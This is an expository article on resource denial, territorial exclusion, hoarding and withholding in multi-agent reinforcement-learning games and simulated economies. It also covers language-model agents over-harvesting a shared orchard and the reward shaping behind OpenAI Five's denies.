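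With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, tagging is worthwhile only if the rival's absence raises the agent's intake by more than 23%. In this example, tagging stops being worthwhile once 0.54 apples grow per step, about four-fifths of what the two agents could pick together. Agents can therefore have reason to leave each other alone even when apples are limited, as long as a rival makes little difference to their intake. In the game itself, even agents with high discount factors did not learn to tag when apples were very abundant.

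This result supports describing the tagging as denial, since the behaviour disappears when the apples a rival takes no longer reduce the agent's own supply. But it doesn't rule out self-defence. When apples are plentiful, the rival has no reason to attack either, so shots fired to avoid being tagged would also disappear. One could separate the two explanations by pairing an agent already trained under scarcity with a rival whose beam does not work. If tagging still increased the agent's reward, the gain would have to come from apples the rival would otherwise have taken.

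### Memory size, network size and Wolfpack

The example above assumes that the agent always hits its target. If attempts can miss, then with γ at 0.99 and the rival's absence doubling the agent's intake, a five-step attempt at tagging is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 23%. Tagging should therefore become more common as agents get better at aiming and less common as they get better at dodging.

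Leibo and colleagues varied how much recent experience each agent stored and learned from, either 100,000 steps or a million. Agents with the larger store tagged less. The researchers' explanation is that extra experience of the other agent improves dodging more than aiming.

The second factor was the size of the neural network. Agents with larger networks tagged more. Hitting a moving rival is difficult, whereas an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player. A small network may lack the capacity to learn to shoot well.

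Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the apple-gathering game but more cooperative in Wolfpack, the second game in the same study. In Wolfpack two agents, the wolves, chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defecting. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. They either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other to arrive. Both methods require a wolf to take account of its partner.

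In both games, larger networks helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder to carry out, which was tagging in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack. Larger networks therefore led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. A higher discount factor led to more defection in both games, and a larger store of experience led to less in both.

An analyst who saw only the four payoffs would have missed the difference and expected similar behaviour in both games, because the researchers found prisoner's dilemmas in each. (Wolfpack also produced versions of chicken and the stag hunt.) The network result limits what anyone can infer from a peaceful agent, because agents with small networks fired less in Gathering even though tagging may have been just as rewarding for an agent able to do it. Similarly, hide-and-seek agents trained on smaller batches never learned to keep the ramps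 from the seekers.

Leibo and colleagues regard agents of this kind as models of habit rather than deliberation. That interpretation needs evidence from inside the networks. The experiment does establish that tagging was emergent, since nobody rewarded or demonstrated it. But tagging falls short of exclusion, because a tagged rival soon came back and neither agent held any ground.

### A commons that can run out

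However greedily the agents behave in Gathering, the apples grow back. In the commons game, Perolat and colleagues made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents leave. If *L* is the number of apples within a distance of two squares of an empty spot, the chance that a new apple appears there on any one step is

$$p(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L = 0 \\ 0.01 & L = 1 \text{ or } 2 \\ 0.05 & L = 3 \text{ or } 4 \\ 0.1 & L > 4 \end{cases}$$

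An empty spot regrows its apple after ten steps on average when five apples are nearby, and after a hundred when there are only one or two. Once agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the episode ends.

An agent that played alone learned to harvest at a pace the apples could sustain. In a group, restraint is harder to learn because others can eat whatever an agent leaves. Suppose leaving one apple on the tree leads to three more later. A lone agent gives up one apple and gets three. With twelve agents equally likely to reach the new apples, the one that held back can expect a quarter of an apple in return. It does better to eat the apple now, although the group loses two apples each time an agent does so.

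Perolat and colleagues saw groups of agents pass through three phases as they trained. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered roughly at random and ate the apples they came across. Using the beam brought them no benefit, and they learned not to use it. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's total harvest was close to its peak.

In the second phase the agents became so good at finding apples that they had collected them all about halfway through each episode and had none left to eat. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2022)* describes this as typical of the game, with agents that act at random usually outscoring agents that have begun to learn.

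The third phase began after about 1,500 episodes. With apples scarce, agents discovered that they could tag a rival who was about to take one. Later in training, they also began to tag each other when apples were more plentiful. Conflict increased steadily, but the harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level.

More fighting led to more apples because each tag removes an eater for 25 steps. If each of twelve agents gets tagged ten times in a 1,000-step episode, only nine are in play on average, and the trees have more time to recover. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents with the tagging beam switched off, the agents often used up the apples well before the end of the episode.

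The harvest became more sustainable in the final phase, but the comparison without the beam suggests that much of the improvement came from agents keeping others out of play. An agent that is out of play for part of the episode can eat as fast as ever the rest of the time and still contribute to a sustainable harvest. Later descriptions can make the recovery sound like self-control. For example, *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It? (2026)* describes agents in the final phase as balancing immediate reward against preserving the commons.

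### The lone tagger and its territory

When all the agents on an open map tag each other, it is hard to tell whether any of them holds territory. To test whether an agent would take over a territory, Perolat and colleagues gave the tagging beam to only one of the twelve. In run after run, that agent kept to a small part of the map, drove the others out of it and collected more apples than they did. The apple supply inside its territory generally stayed healthy, while the other eleven agents stripped the rest of the map.

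The territory survived because an agent gained more from leaving apples unpicked once it had shut out the others. In the example above, an agent that left an apple could expect only a quarter of an apple in return, because eleven others could take what grew. An agent that has kept them out can expect all three apples that grow back. It then faces nearly the same problem as an agent playing alone, and agents playing alone had already learned to harvest sustainably. The tagger does not need to care about the orchard or have a different reward for this to happen. Exclusion preserved only the part of the commons that one agent controlled.

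The tagger probably kept the other agents out of its territory. Recordings of play show it driving them away, and they are unlikely to have stayed out from lack of interest, because they had stripped their own part of the map while the tagger's still had apples. The researchers measured how widely each agent roamed and how much it earned, but switching off the beam in the middle of an episode would show whether tagging kept the others out. Each tag soon wore off, so the tagger had to keep defending its territory.

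The experiment has the same weakness as the team lock in hide-and-seek, because the designers supplied the power to exclude. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that they had to give one agent an advantage. Its eleven neighbours could neither retaliate nor defend a patch of their own. The result shows what an agent learns to do when only it can use force, but not whether agents with equal powers would form territories.

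### Entrances and inequality

The researchers let all twelve agents tag and varied the map. They built four maps, three of which had walls that enclosed separate regions of apples. On one, each region had a single entrance. Another also had single entrances, but apples grew more densely in the top left region and so came back faster there. A third had two extra entrances to each region, and the fourth had no interior walls.

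Outcomes were more unequal on maps where agents could easily exclude others. With a beam five squares wide, an agent can guard a room with one entrance by watching that entrance. If the room has three entrances, a rival can come in through one while the agent is watching another, and without walls there is no entrance to guard.

When regions are easy to guard, inequality depends partly on how many there are. The maps had four regions for twelve agents. If four agents each held one region and harvested equally while the other eight got nothing, the equality measure would be 0.33, compared with 1 if all twelve did equally well.

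The first agent to learn to exclude others could take most of the rewards for a long time. Perolat and colleagues tracked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. Its advantage eventually faded on the map with single entrances and equal regions, but the others never caught up when one region was richer. Late learners on the first map could probably match the leader by holding an equally good region, while on the second an experienced agent was already guarding the only best one. On maps with several entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

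The inequality that exclusion produces varies in size and duration. It lasted longest when regions differed in quality and a few agents could defend the good ones with little effort.

### Tagging is the best choice for each agent and a poor one for the group

The definition of a social dilemma given earlier covers two players. For larger groups, Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots a player's payoff from each of two choices against the number of other players who make one of those choices. They compared a policy that tags with one that doesn't.

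After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers no matter how many other agents tagged. Tagging was therefore a dominant choice, and the only stable outcome was for everyone to tag. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag and the rest did, so the agents together earned less by all tagging than they could have.

The group still did best with some taggers. Trained agents harvest so quickly that a few taggers probably help by reducing the number of agents gathering apples at any moment, while too many waste time on chasing, aiming and sitting out. So tagging could restore the harvest in the third phase of training and still be more common than was good for the group.

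The incentives also changed as the agents learned. After only 500 episodes, switching one agent from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000, once there were more than five non-taggers, the same switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. This was probably because the taggers had one fewer rival to fight, while the non-taggers had one more competitor in the unprotected part of the map.

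### Rooms, partners and painted walls

Later researchers turned the commons game into a standard test. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) used a version called HarvestPatch in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It has six players and isolated patches of apples. Tagging again earns no reward, and it removes the tagged player for 50 steps. Each missing apple has a 1 in 40 chance of regrowing per step when its patch has three or more apples left, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance when one is left.

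McKee and colleagues trained some agents on a single map and others on up to 10,000 maps, then had them play together. An agent earned the most when it had trained on one map and its five companions had trained on 10,000, and the least in the reverse case. The pattern held on maps that none of the agents had seen. McKee and colleagues do not attribute it to tagging, and broadly trained agents may leave more apples for others. An agent's high score in a commons may therefore depend more on its neighbours than on the agent itself.

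*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 games for groups of agents, several of them about holding territory. In Closed, a version of the commons game, a single player can defend a room full of apples. The designers expect agents to learn to harvest sustainably more easily if they first learn to keep others out. In Partnership, the room has two entrances and needs two defenders. Each must trust the other to guard its side and not to overharvest. An agent tagged out of the room must get past a defender to return.

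Instead of excluding each other from these rooms, agents could take turns at the apples, which could give the group as large a harvest without the inequality. Agapiou and colleagues report that they have never seen agents learn this spontaneously. Taking turns would require a lot of trust, since an agent that leaves the room has no guarantee of getting back in. They also point out that their scoring would not reward it, because the score is the average return of the agents under test, which is the same whether they share the apples or one of them takes everything.

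For the open version of the commons game, the designers trained the test opponents alongside other agents that earned a bonus for firing the beam. The opponents earned rewards only for apples, but they learned to fire quickly at anyone nearby. Their aggression was emergent by the definition used here, because nobody rewarded them for it. But it depended on the bonus given to the other agents, so it is poor evidence of what agents would learn from scarcity alone.

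In the Territory games in the same collection, players earn reward by holding territory. They paint walls in their own colour, and after 25 steps a painted wall begins to reward its owner at random, about once every hundred steps, until someone else paints over it. Claiming as many walls as possible is therefore neither hoarding nor emergent, because the designers reward it directly. Players can also remove each other. Two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode, so an attacker needs to succeed only once, unlike the tagger in the commons game. All the removed player's walls then become unclaimed. The hits themselves earn no reward, so an agent that learns to remove a neighbour and take its walls has learned to exclude it.

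In Rooms, one of these games, each of nine players starts in a separate room and can claim its walls in peace. Players can also break through walls to invade other rooms, but a destroyed wall never gives anyone reward again. An invader leaves its own room undefended, which gives its neighbours a reason to invade. Agapiou and colleagues warn that one greedy player can therefore set off wider conflict. They are describing the incentives they built into the game, not how often trained agents fall into such a conflict.

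### Farming without ownership

The lone tagger preserved its apples by excluding others. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can improve a food supply but cannot own it. The agents can gather a wild plant that gives a low reward, or cultivate a better one by spreading seeds, carrying water and pulling up a weed that would otherwise crowd out the crop. Each of these actions requires a small immediate sacrifice for a later benefit, and any agent can eat the crop.

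Groups of four learned to farm only when wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high, at 0.999 in the clearest case. The same conditions led to tagging in Gathering. Scarcity and a long horizon evidently favour actions that give up reward now for reward later, rather than aggression in particular. Whether an agent tags its neighbour or waters a plant depends on which actions the game allows.

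Farming did not become established in groups of more than about five, because some agents ate the crop without helping to grow it, which gave the others less and less reason to tend it. An apple left on the tree poses the same problem, except that here an agent must also work to produce the food that others take. Farming spread in larger groups once Hamon and colleagues let successful agents produce copies that inherited their policies. Groups then grew to 32, the largest number the simulation allowed. The copying rule itself didn't favour cooperation, since free riders had the same chance to multiply as farmers. Excluding others is therefore only one way to make tending a shared resource worthwhile, and a small group or inherited behaviour can also do so.

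The agents kept farming when wild food became plentiful again, since farming could still earn more than gathering.

### Language models in a shared orchard

The most recent experiment uses large language models instead of trained game-players. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts five agents in an orchard with six patches. Apples differ in colour and ripeness. The agents have to discover which are worth most, but they are told in the instructions that a patch eaten bare never regrows, and that a beam will send another agent back to a starting point and freeze it for 12 steps. Firing the beam earns no points. Each team plays five rounds of at most 400 steps on the same map, and the agents write themselves notes between rounds.

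All eight models that Guo and colleagues tested used up the orchard in every round when they played in teams of identical copies. Most did little better than a simple program that eats apples as soon as it can. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 13.5 points per agent, against 10.2 for the next model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Its teams kept the orchard alive much longer by waiting for apples to regrow, but even they became less patient. From the third round on, nearly all the Claude agents concluded in their notes that holding back was not worthwhile because the other agents, which were copies of the same model reasoning in the same way, stripped the patches anyway.

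The researchers also ran a mixed team of one Claude agent and four other models. Claude's advantage disappeared, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the weaker teams. The agent still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. These results come from only three maps per condition, though the orchard ran out consistently across all of them.

To check that the orchard was a social dilemma, Guo and colleagues told some copies of one model to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. The selfish agents earned more however many cooperators they played with, so agents had both greed and fear as reasons to be selfish. The agents in the commons game had to discover how the orchard dies by running out of apples. These models were given a full explanation, but it was not enough to change the outcome.

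The agents could also remove rivals, and at least some tried. In one game the Claude agent identified a neighbour, E, as the main culprit and noted afterwards that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." Two shots were almost certainly too few, because each removed E for only 12 steps plus the time it needed to walk back, while rivals on these maps stripped whole patches within about 65 steps. The tagger in the commons game defended its territory by firing at intruders repeatedly, but it had practised for thousands of episodes and its neighbours could not fire back. The Claude agent had five rounds, and all four of its neighbours had beams too.

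## Stockpiling and withholding in simulated economies

In the apple-gathering games, each apple becomes reward as soon as an agent picks it, so the agent has nothing to stockpile. Simulated economies make hoarding possible by giving agents an inventory, which lets them gather goods and use or sell them hundreds of steps later. The evidence that trained agents hoard is much weaker than the evidence that they deny resources to others, as when they lock away ramps or tag rivals. In these economies, they mostly save, specialise and trade.

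Stock counts as hoarded only if it exceeds a sensible reserve and sits idle until the simulation resets. An agent that holds goods to sell them at a better price is speculating. Withholding means keeping goods off the market to raise the price of the rest. It is harder to detect than hoarding because an agent can withhold by producing less, which leaves no stock to count.

### Wood, stone and coins

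*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and pays its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Their 2021 revision, published under the same title, added games with ten agents on larger maps.

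The reward at each step is the change in the agent's utility,

$$u = \frac{C^{\,1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where *C* is the number of coins it holds and *L* is all the labour it has done so far. The 2021 version sets η at 0.23, so each extra coin is worth less to a richer agent. Building a house costs 2.1 units of labour. By this formula, a house that pays 10 coins stops being worth the labour once its builder has about 900 coins.

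A crude test for hoarding would flag coins, because they never leave the economy and every coin earned is still in some agent's inventory at the reset. The designers reward agents for holding coins, though, so a pile of coins is closer to a score than to a stock of supplies.

Wood and stone are a better test because an agent earns nothing from them until it builds with them or sells them. Gathering one unit takes 0.21 units of labour, so an agent that ended with 20 spare units of material would have wasted as much labour as it takes to build two houses. The reward therefore discourages hoarding materials, but only mildly. The main results cover coins, labour and trade but not leftover materials, so they don't show whether the agents wasted any.

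Agents in simulated economies do specialise. In a typical game from 2020, the two least skilled agents gathered and sold materials, one wood and the other stone. The most skilled agent spent nearly all its time building. The remaining agent built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling. Each agent had learned which work earned it the most for its effort, without being assigned a role.

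### Moving income between tax years

Both versions add a planner that sets income tax rates for ten tax years of 100 steps each. An agent's income is the increase in its coins over the year, and tax revenue is shared equally among all agents. Agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income when top tax rates were relatively low.

When tax rates fall as income rises, an agent can lower its total tax by earning unevenly from year to year. Suppose, for illustration, that the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but one that earns nothing in one year and 200 in the other pays 70. If the revenue is shared equally among four agents, each gets a quarter of its own tax back, so the uneven earner ends up 22.5 coins better off. If the two rates were swapped, earning unevenly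 would raise the agent's tax from 40 to 70. Zheng and colleagues did not see the tactic under a schedule based on US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

Shifting income could involve stockpiling, because wood and stone do not count as income until they become coins. An agent could gather materials throughout a low-income year and build houses with them the next. The studies describe agents moving labour and income between years but do not track whether they carried materials over. If they did, this would be saving rather than hoarding, since the materials were eventually used to build houses.

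### Houses as walls

A house also blocks movement for every agent except its owner. On maps where narrow passages connect the areas that hold wood and stone, an agent could build across a passage and exclude everyone else until the reset. It would also earn coins for building there.

The clearest exclusion in the AI Economist came from human players. In 2020 the researchers ran 125 games, each with four paid participants who earned a cash bonus that rose with their utility. Some players blocked others from areas with resources or trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues write that the trained agents instead learned "a strategy that does not include blocking". The 2021 version has no human players and does not report trained agents using houses to shut others out.

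The comparison is flawed because people and trained agents played under different rules. The researchers turned trading off for the human players because they had found no trading interface that people could use easily. The human players therefore couldn't buy wood that a rival had collected, as the trained agents could. Moving and gathering also didn't count as labour for the human players, so they could walk to a good blocking position with little penalty.

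Zheng and colleagues suggest that the trained agents stood to profit from trade and had no reason to waste time building barriers. The point about trade is convincing because a skilled builder depends on its suppliers and, in the 2021 version, starts in an area with no wood or stone. The point about wasted time is weaker because a house earns the same income wherever it stands, so using one to block others adds only some extra walking.

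The training method may also have discouraged blocking. All the agents shared one neural network, so whatever one learned became available to the rest, and none could get a head start by learning to exclude others first. In the commons game, where each agent learned separately, the first to do so could stay ahead for a long time. Training a new group with separate networks, free movement and no trading would show whether blocking is a human habit or a sensible response to the rules the people faced.

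### Merchants

In the original game, a finished house cannot be sold, so agents cannot speculate in houses. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) lets agents trade both houses and the skill of building them. It compares how much agents build and trade under different systems of government, but does not test whether they hold houses for resale.

Better evidence on buying for resale comes from Fruit Market, the game in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Apple farmers harvest apples easily but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting bananas from a ripe tree. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For banana farmers, the harvest chances and rewards are reversed. Agents barter by offering up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other. Fruit does not spoil, and agents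 can carry it for the whole 1,000-step episode.

On one map, walls separated an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them. Agents could trade across the walls but not walk through them, so only those in the middle could trade with both sides. When the researchers cut the number of trees in the neutral region to a quarter, some agents there became merchants. An apple farmer would buy three apples for one banana on the apple-rich side, then carry them to the other side and sell them at three bananas for every two apples. At those prices, a merchant who spent one banana would get back four and a half.

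To act as a merchant, an apple farmer has to give up a banana worth 8 points for apples worth 3, and it recovers the loss only after crossing the region. Two of the four apple farmers in the middle learned to do this early, as did two of the four banana farmers. The apple merchants earned 22% more than the other apple farmers in the middle, and the banana merchants earned 32% more than the other banana farmers. No merchants appeared when the neutral region had at least half its normal number of trees, presumably because agents could grow enough to sell.

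Merchants hold goods in order to resell them, so their stocks might look like hoards for part of the episode. The study records how much fruit each agent obtained, by harvest or trade, and how much it ate or passed on. The difference is the stock left at the reset. These are averages per episode over the last quarter of training:

| Agent in the neutral region | Merchant? | Fruit obtained | Left at the reset | Share left |
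|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple farmer 1 | yes | 247.8 | 4.6 | 1.9% |
| Apple farmer 2 | yes | 269.1 | 4.3 | 1.6% |
| Apple farmer 3 | late in training | 211.3 | 2.8 | 1.3% |
| Apple farmer 4 | no | 181.5 | 2.3 | 1.3% |
| Banana farmer 1 | yes | 295.0 | 6.0 | 2.0% |
| Banana farmer 2 | no | 194.4 | 2.8 | 1.4% |
| Banana farmer 3 | yes | 266.4 | 5.0 | 1.9% |
| Banana farmer 4 | no | 194.0 | 3.2 | 1.6% |

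The stock an agent held at the reset is the most that could have sat unused since any earlier step, so even the merchant with the most left over had at most six unused fruit on average, out of nearly 300. Six fruit is about what three trees yield in one harvest. The merchants kept more than the farmers, as expected of agents that carry goods to market, but they ate or sold almost everything they held.

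Carrying a reserve was important for learning to trade. An agent that has not eaten for 30 steps loses a point per step until it eats. When the researchers removed this penalty, agents carried less than one fruit of each kind on average and hardly ever traded. Most ate what they picked straight away, and many spent their time slowly harvesting the fruit they preferred. With the penalty, they kept some spare fruit against hunger, which gave them something to offer when they tried the trading actions. The saving was emergent, because the designers had rewarded regular eating rather than storing food, although the penalty pushed agents towards it.

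### Withholding supply

A seller can sometimes earn more by selling less. Suppose it sells *q* units in a market where total sales are *Q*, the price is *P* and each extra unit costs *c* to produce. If the other sellers don't react, a small cut in its sales raises its profit when

$$\frac{P-c}{P} < \frac{q/Q}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Withholding pays for sellers with a large share of the market and a thin profit margin, especially if buyers can't easily do without the product.

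An electricity company, for example, might have five power stations, each producing 10 units at a cost of 30 per unit. With all five running, the price is 40 and the company makes a profit of 500. If closing one station raises the price to 45, the company's profit rises to 600. A test for unused stock would not detect this, because the missing electricity was never generated. Detecting it would require looking for stations that stood idle while the price was above their running cost.

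Agents in Fruit Market have little reason to do anything similar. In the standard game, five apple farmers compete, so each has about a fifth of the market. With an elasticity of 1, withholding would be profitable only if the profit margin were below 20%. But an apple farmer that trades an apple for a banana gains 8 points and may have lost only half a point walking to get the apple, a margin of about 94%. Withholding an apple would therefore lose the farmer far more than the higher price could gain. In the region with few trees, the apple farmers sold 96% of the apples they obtained and ate about half of the rest.

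The building game with four agents comes closer to the conditions for withholding, because a single agent may gather most of the wood for sale. But if it asked too much, the builder could gather its own wood, and in the 2020 version the most skilled builder gathered more for itself under one of the tax schedules. The 2021 version also caps the price of a unit at 10 coins, and it describes no gatherer holding wood back. None of these economies provides a documented case of trained agents withholding supply to raise prices, and none puts agents in the position of the power company, with a large market share and a thin margin.

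### Leaving food for a thief

Fruit Market handles every exchange automatically, so neither side can cheat. When its designers replaced trade offers with actions for dropping fruit or handing it over, agents almost immediately stopped using those actions. An agent that finds fruit on the ground does best to eat it, so an agent that drops fruit usually loses it.

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), agents learned to trade by dropping food. Four agents gather fruit and greens by day and stay close to a campfire at night, because they lose up to 10 points for each step they spend in the dark. At each step, an agent eats 0.1 units of each food it carries, earning 1 point if it has both kinds and 0.1 if it has only one. Agents can carry unlimited amounts of food.

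With nothing else to do at night, agents eventually discovered how to swap food. Each puts down half a unit, then steps over to collect what its partner left. They stay one square apart, so each has time to take its food back if the other cheats. When Garbus and Pollack took control of individual agents and tried to cheat those agents' regular partners, every partner got its food back.

The game offers an unusually good opportunity to hoard. Agents get an extra point for every newly grown unit they gather, even if they never eat it. In some trials, patches of one food held six units, but an agent can eat only 4.8 units in the 48 steps of a day and night. An agent that gathered such a patch on each of the four days and never traded would collect 24 units but could eat no more than 18 in the 180-step episode. The reward for gathering would have directly encouraged it to hoard the remaining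 six or more.

Before the agents learned to swap, those with plenty of food sometimes put some down and got nothing in return. They had already earned the points for gathering it, and keeping food they would never eat gained them nothing. Garbus and Pollack see "no benefit to hoarding" in this situation. Once swapping became established, agents ate what they had left after trading.

In one of the five main trials, an agent gave up food for a different reason. Two agents, blue and orange, shared a fruit patch, while pink had a patch of greens to itself. Each night pink dropped some greens away from the spot where it traded with blue. Orange went to collect them, which left pink and blue to trade without interference. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, a term from research on food sharing for letting others take food because it isn't worth defending.

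To check that the offering mattered, the researchers took control of pink and kept it from dropping the greens. Orange then moved between the two traders to take the fruit that blue had put down. This reduced pink's access to the fruit, but orange also stood to gain the fruit, so the behaviour is at least partly ordinary taking rather than denial. Pink gave up little by making the offering, since it loses about 0.5 points with half a unit and gains about 4.5 from a single swap.

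### Storage costs, spoilage and the reset

Fruit Market and the campfire game let agents store food for nothing, which affects what training can teach them. Suppose a good is worth *v* when the agent finally uses it, *k* steps from now. If it has a chance σ of spoiling at each step and costs *c* per step to store while it lasts, its value now is

$$V = \big(\gamma(1-\sigma)\big)^{k} v - c\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(\gamma(1-\sigma)\big)^{j}$$

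With a discount factor γ of 0.998, as in the 2021 AI Economist, a unit of a resource that will be worth 1 in 100 steps is worth 0.82 now if it cannot spoil and storage is free. A 1% chance of spoiling per step reduces its present value to 0.30. With no spoilage but a storage cost of 0.005 per step, it is worth 0.36. An agent that could sell the unit today for 0.5 should therefore keep it only in the first of these three cases.

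For a unit that the agent will never use, *v* is 0 and only the storage cost remains. When storage is free, keeping the unit and discarding it are worth the same, so training gives the agent no incentive to do either. Leftover goods in such a game are therefore weak evidence of a tendency to accumulate. A small storage charge would give agents a reason to discard goods they don't need, so a stockpile kept despite the charge would be much stronger evidence. Rewarding agents for collecting can instead teach them to pick up more than they need, as with surplus keys or shields in other games.

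Storage can also replace trade. Garbus and Pollack found that when food patches were too rich, an agent could gather fruit one day and greens the next, living partly on leftovers, and had less need for a trading partner. They suggest limiting how much an agent can carry. This would cap hoards and make trade more valuable.

Agents in both games may have had some goods left over because they did not know the reset was near. The fruit traders' observations did not include a clock. The campfire agents could see how dark it was but were not told which day it was, and the episode sometimes ended while they were still trading.

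A fairer test of hoarding would show agents how many steps remain, charge them a little for storage and give no reward for gathering or holding goods. If they still regularly finished with more stock than they had ever drawn on, they would be hoarding at their own expense. But if they earned more because the goods they kept back raised the price of the rest, they would be withholding.

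## Denial that was rewarded or copied: Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The agents that locked ramps or tagged rivals received no reward for doing so and had no examples to copy. Denial is harder to call emergent in commercial strategy games, because human players have been denying each other resources for years and the designers of the best-known agents drew on what those players know. OpenAI gave its Dota 2 agent a bonus for one form of denial. DeepMind trained its StarCraft II agent on recordings of human games before letting it learn from its own.

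### What players deny each other

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march out from both bases and fight when they meet. A hero earns gold for equipment by landing the killing blow, or last hit, on an enemy creep. A hero can also kill one of its own side's creeps when that creep is nearly dead, which players call a deny. The enemy then gets no gold for that creep and less of the experience that heroes need to grow stronger. This is almost pure denial, because killing friendly creeps with no enemy around would only weaken the hero's side.

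Teams also deny each other territory. Towers protect the routes to each base, so a team that destroys the enemy's towers can safely gather gold on the enemy's side of the map, leaving the enemy less room to gather its own.

In StarCraft II, workers mine minerals at a base, and the player spends the minerals on more workers, buildings and an army. Only a limited number of workers can mine efficiently at each base, so players expand by building new ones. Killing workers immediately cuts an opponent's income, and destroying each new base keeps that income from growing.

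### The reward for a deny

OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, learned by self-play over ten months. Its designers wanted it to win, but a game lasts about 45 minutes and 20,000 steps, so a reward for winning alone would come very late. They added rewards for events that human players generally consider good or bad. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list all of them, including these:

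| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | the hero |
| Last hit on an enemy creep | −0.16 | the hero |
| Deny | 0.15 | the hero |
| Own courier dies | −2 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | the hero |

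The number for a last hit is negative because it offsets part of the reward for the gold and experience that a last hit also brings. The designers thought the combined reward was too high, so they used the negative number to reduce it to about 0.4. A deny gives the hero a direct bonus of 0.15, over a third as much.

OpenAI Five's designers explicitly rewarded denies, so the behavior is not emergent. The same is true of much of its territorial play. A team that destroys towers to open up the enemy's half of the map earns a large reward for each tower, regardless of how it uses the ground afterwards.

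### How a rival's missing gold becomes reward

The designers also made the rewards zero-sum. From each hero's own reward ρ, they subtracted the average reward of the five enemies:

$$r_i = \rho_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{enemies}} \rho_j$$

Suppose an enemy hero is about to gain 100 gold. That would give it a reward of 0.6 and raise the enemy team's average reward by 0.12, so each hero on the other team would lose 0.12. If one of them prevents the gain, all five avoid that loss. This benefits each of them as much as picking up 20 gold would, though nobody on the team has any more gold than before.

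This works only for gold the enemy has not yet gained. The gold term did not subtract reward when a hero spent or lost gold, so making an enemy lose gold it already held would not raise anyone's reward through that term.

The subtraction can also turn a penalty for one team into a bonus for the other. Each team has a courier that carries purchases from the shop to its heroes. If the courier dies, every hero on that team gets −2, so the team's average falls by 2 and every opposing hero gains 2. The list of rewards has no entry for killing the enemy's courier, but doing so earns a hero as much as 13 denies.

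A deny earns the direct bonus and also reduces the amount subtracted for the enemy's rewards. If the enemy would otherwise have made a last hit worth 0.4, the deny saves each hero up to 0.08, and the hero that made it also gets the 0.15 bonus. The bonus is about two-thirds of that hero's gain of 0.23, but only about a quarter of the whole team's gain of 0.55. (Both calculations slightly overstate the saving, because the enemy still gets some experience.) Berner and colleagues could also set how far teammates shared their rewards, and found that less sharing helped early in training, although full sharing was the eventual aim. The direct bonus therefore probably mattered most while the heroes were first learning to deny.

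### Shaping rewards that change the goal

Reward shaping does not have to change what an agent ultimately learns to do. Suppose the designers assign every state of the game a score Φ(*s*), such as a measure of how far ahead the team is, and add this reward at each step:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

An agent that moves to a better state gains reward, and one that falls back loses it. Over a whole episode, the discounted extras cancel except for the first and last terms:

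$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is 0 at the end of every game, the total extra reward depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not control. This reward makes good moves easier to discover but cannot make a losing policy score higher than a winning one.

Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on this method, but point out that its guarantees do not apply to them. The gold reward would come close to fitting the formula if a hero lost 0.006 for each unit of gold it spent or lost, but the hero keeps the reward after the gold is gone. No later penalty cancels the 0.15 bonus for each deny either, so in principle an agent could deny more creeps than is good for its chances of winning.

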